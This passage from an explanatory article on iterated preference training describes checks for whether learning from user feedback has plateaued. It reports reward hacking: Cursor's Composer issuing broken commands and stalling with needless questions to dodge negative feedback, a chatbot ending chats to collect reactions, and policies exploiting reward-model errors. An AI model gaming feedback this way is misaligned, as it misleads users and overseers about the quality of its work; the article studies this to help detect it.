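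A convincing explanation for the smaller changes is that the chosen and rejected answers in the popular data sets usually take the same stance and differ in style or length. To test this, the researchers created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was always preferred, DPO increased support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15. When the opposing answer was preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. PPO hardly moved it in either case, probably because of the KL penalty, since a weaker penalty allowed more change.

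An estimate of people's values can settle without the model learning anything about them. If both answers in every pair take the same stance, comparisons cannot show which stance people prefer, so the model roughly keeps the stance it had after fine-tuning. More rounds of the same kind would not change that stance, and its stability would not show whether people agree with it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers found a similar pattern in 2026. They trained versions of two Gemini models with supervised fine-tuning alone and compared them with the released versions, which had been through every training stage. The versions performed very similarly on tests of moral dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating at programming tasks. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini.

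Human preferences can still enter through fine-tuning. Llama 2 and CharacterFlywheel both fine-tuned models on answers that a reward model had selected, so people's judgments affected the models before any reinforcement learning. To find out what ongoing feedback has changed, a developer therefore has to measure the model's values before and after both stages.

### Products that learn every day

Some products now update much more often than once a week. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the homepage of the Chinese shopping site Taobao and trains on users' clicks every day. In a ten-day test, daily updates consistently raised the share of suggestions that people clicked. The programming tool company Cursor reported in 2026 that it uses billions of tokens from users' interactions to release a new version of its coding model, Composer, about every five hours.

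According to a summary by daily.dev, this made users 2.28% more likely to keep Composer's edits and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But the model also learned to avoid bad feedback without doing better work. It issued broken commands that received no negative reward, and it delayed edits by asking unnecessary questions. In CharacterFlywheel, the thumbs-up signal instead discouraged useful questions, and neither signal measures whether a question was useful.

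An earlier experiment shows why a successful live test can be misleading. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot to produce answers that users would mark with a "love" reaction. A moderate version received 9.7% more of these reactions than the original, and an aggressive version received 28% more. But the aggressive version also started to end conversations for no reason. If its users, like those Nie and colleagues studied, tended to react at the end of a chat, saying goodbye would have been an easy way to earn reactions. As with GPT-4o, the live test had the same bias as the training signal, so the faulty version scored higher. The researchers noticed the problem by reading the conversations.

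### Check 1: fresh judgments on fixed prompts

A developer can start to check whether learning has settled by asking people to compare the new version's answers with the old version's on a fixed set of prompts that training never uses. Each round needs new judgments because nobody has seen the new answers before. Changing the prompts between rounds may itself change the results. Nie and colleagues updated their prompts periodically, which kept the test close to current use but makes distant versions harder to compare. It also helps to show the same people some old pairs again to check whether their preferences have changed.

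The usual sign of a plateau is a win rate close to 50%, but a small test will often produce one by chance. With $n$ independent comparisons and a true win rate near one half, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}}.$$

| Comparisons | Standard error | Lowest win rate two standard errors above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 60.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 53.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 51.0% |
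| 100,000 | 0.16 points | 50.3% |

A 51% win rate in 1,000 comparisons is consistent with a true win rate of about 48% to 54%, so the new version could be slightly worse or clearly better.

Suppose a team stops retraining after three inconclusive tests in a row, and every new version truly wins 52% of the time. Each test of 1,000 comparisons has about a 76% chance of being inconclusive, so the team has a 43% chance of stopping after the first three rounds even though every version was an improvement. To claim a plateau, the team should choose the smallest change that matters and collect enough data to rule it out. Ruling out a change of one percentage point in either direction takes about 10,000 comparisons, even if the observed result is exactly 50%.

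The real error is often larger than the formula gives, because judgments from the same person tend to be alike. If 100 people make ten comparisons each, and the correlation between two judgments by the same person is 0.1, then the 1,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 526 independent ones. The standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.2 points.

Unreliable labels can hide progress too. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues asked three annotators to judge each pair. When they tested against one randomly chosen label per pair, a reward model trained on unanimous judgments scored 59.0%, the same as an untrained one. But on pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9%. The unanimous pairs are probably easier than most, so 70.9% overstates the model's general accuracy.

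### Check 2: agreement between successive reward models

The next step is to give the two latest reward models the same pairs of answers and count how often they rank a pair differently. The pairs should come from the current policy, since two models can rank old answers the same way but differ on new ones. Frequent differences show that the estimate is still changing.

Agreement between successive reward models is weaker evidence that training has settled, because the models usually share most of their data. The user in the earlier example came to prefer detail after starting a course, but the pooled estimate still favoured brief answers a month later. The old and new reward models would therefore have agreed even though the user's preference had changed.

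A better test is to see how well the existing reward model predicts a new batch before training on it. Nie and colleagues report the figures needed for this. The second column below shows how accurately each model predicted the next batch, and the third shows the accuracy of its successor, which had trained on data from that batch:

| Latest data in the reward model | Next batch, before training on it | Next batch, after training on it |
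|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% |
| October 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% |
| November 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% |

The two columns would move closer together if the estimate were settling, but the gap between them was 15 points, then 17, then 12, so the reward model still had a lot to learn from each batch. On a second kind of data, from conversations the annotators held themselves, the models did little better than chance on the next batch. New kinds of answers, new product features or changes in what annotators found engaging could all have contributed, although the team kept its guidelines largely the same.

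The paper gives a more favourable assessment, citing a rise in accuracy on all the batches together from 65.2% to 74.6%. But this figure would rise even if what the models learned from one batch didn't help on the others, because each later model had trained on more of the batches in the test.

### Check 3: reward models trained on different data

Comparing two reward models trained on separate data can reveal errors that successive reward models share. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy using the first model and used the second only to score the results. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first. A developer who watched only the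 first model's scores would have seen steady improvement. Larger reward models were less prone to this exploitation.

Meta made a similar check on Llama 2 with a more general reward model trained on public data, and found no such divergence. When GPT-4 was the judge, the latest version beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time, a smaller lead than Meta's own reward models had shown. On a different set of prompts, human evaluators preferred the largest Llama 2 model to ChatGPT in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, which puts the two about level.

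In CharacterFlywheel, this kind of check would have flagged version 12 before its release. The paper's text describes 70.7% and 43.7% as win rates on two kinds of conversation, while a caption attributes them to reward models trained on each kind. On either reading, one figure favored the new version and the other did not.

Agreement between the reward models does not show that they are right, because both halves of the data could lead to the same failures, as Bai and colleagues warn. Splitting the data at random can reveal mistakes that depend on which comparisons a model was trained on, but not a bias that all the raters share.

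### Check 4: live tests against an old version

A live test should compare the new version with an older one as well as with its predecessor, because small changes add up. Suppose each of ten new versions beats its predecessor 51% of the time. A test of 1,000 comparisons would usually miss a difference that small. But by the Bradley–Terry formula, the tenth version would beat the original about 60% of the time, which the same test would almost certainly detect. If each version won 49% of the time, the tenth would beat the original about 40% of the time, and a team that tested only neighbouring versions might never notice the decline.

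In CharacterFlywheel's human evaluations before launch, new versions beat their predecessors by small margins, with win rates between 50.2% and 52.5%. Against GPT-4o, a fixed opponent, the win rate rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7. By the same formula, version 7 would beat version 3 about 59% of the time. The reward model overestimated the win rates against predecessors, putting them at 53.6% to 57.6%.

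Testing a model against its previous version is still useful for catching a sudden failure, and it can take very little extra work. When annotators compared answers for the next round of Llama 2 training, some of the answers came from the new version and some from the previous one, so the same judgments served as both training data and a test.

Keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on an old version for several months would show whether a new version's gains last after the novelty wears off. It could also reveal gradual changes in users that a seven-day test is too short to detect. The developer has to compare the groups on something the model did not train on, such as whether users later regret the time they spent. The group on the old version misses improvements in the meantime, but the developer should not withhold safety fixes from it.

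### When narrower answers look like settling

All four checks can give a false result if the policy's answers have become too similar. Bai and colleagues note that RLHF tends to make outputs less varied, which limits what can be learned from the next round of comparisons.

Suppose a policy gives brief answers 98% of the time, and a developer collects 1,000 comparisons between pairs of its answers. Only about 39 of the pairs will contain one brief and one detailed answer, compared with about 500 if the policy gave each kind half the time. Suppose also that the user used to pick the brief answer 75% of the time but now picks the detailed one 70% of the time. The user will then pick the brief answer in about 12 of the 39 mixed pairs. Adding these 39 comparisons to 1,000 older ones between brief and detailed answers lowers the estimated reward gap between the two kinds only from 1.10 to 1.01.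 The reward model looks stable because it has hardly any evidence of the change.

The win rate is just as uninformative. If the previous version gave brief answers 97% of the time and the new one gives them 98% of the time, most comparisons are between two brief answers, and the user chooses between them more or less at random. The new version would win about 50.3% of the time if the user still preferred brief answers and 49.8% if the user now preferred detail. No test of ordinary size could distinguish these figures, even though the new version usually gives the user the kind of answer they want only in the first case.

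Developers can keep the comparisons varied. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to several models at once, drawn from different rounds and stages of training. For Llama 2, Meta took the two answers in each pair from different versions of the model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The reinforcement-trained model needed a higher temperature to produce its best candidates, so Meta had to adjust the setting as training went on. A developer can also count the pairs whose answers are nearly identical and calculate the win rate separately for the pairs that differ. If the share of pairs that differ shrinks from round to round while the overall win rate approaches 50%, the answers have become more alike, and the developer cannot yet tell whether people are satisfied with them.
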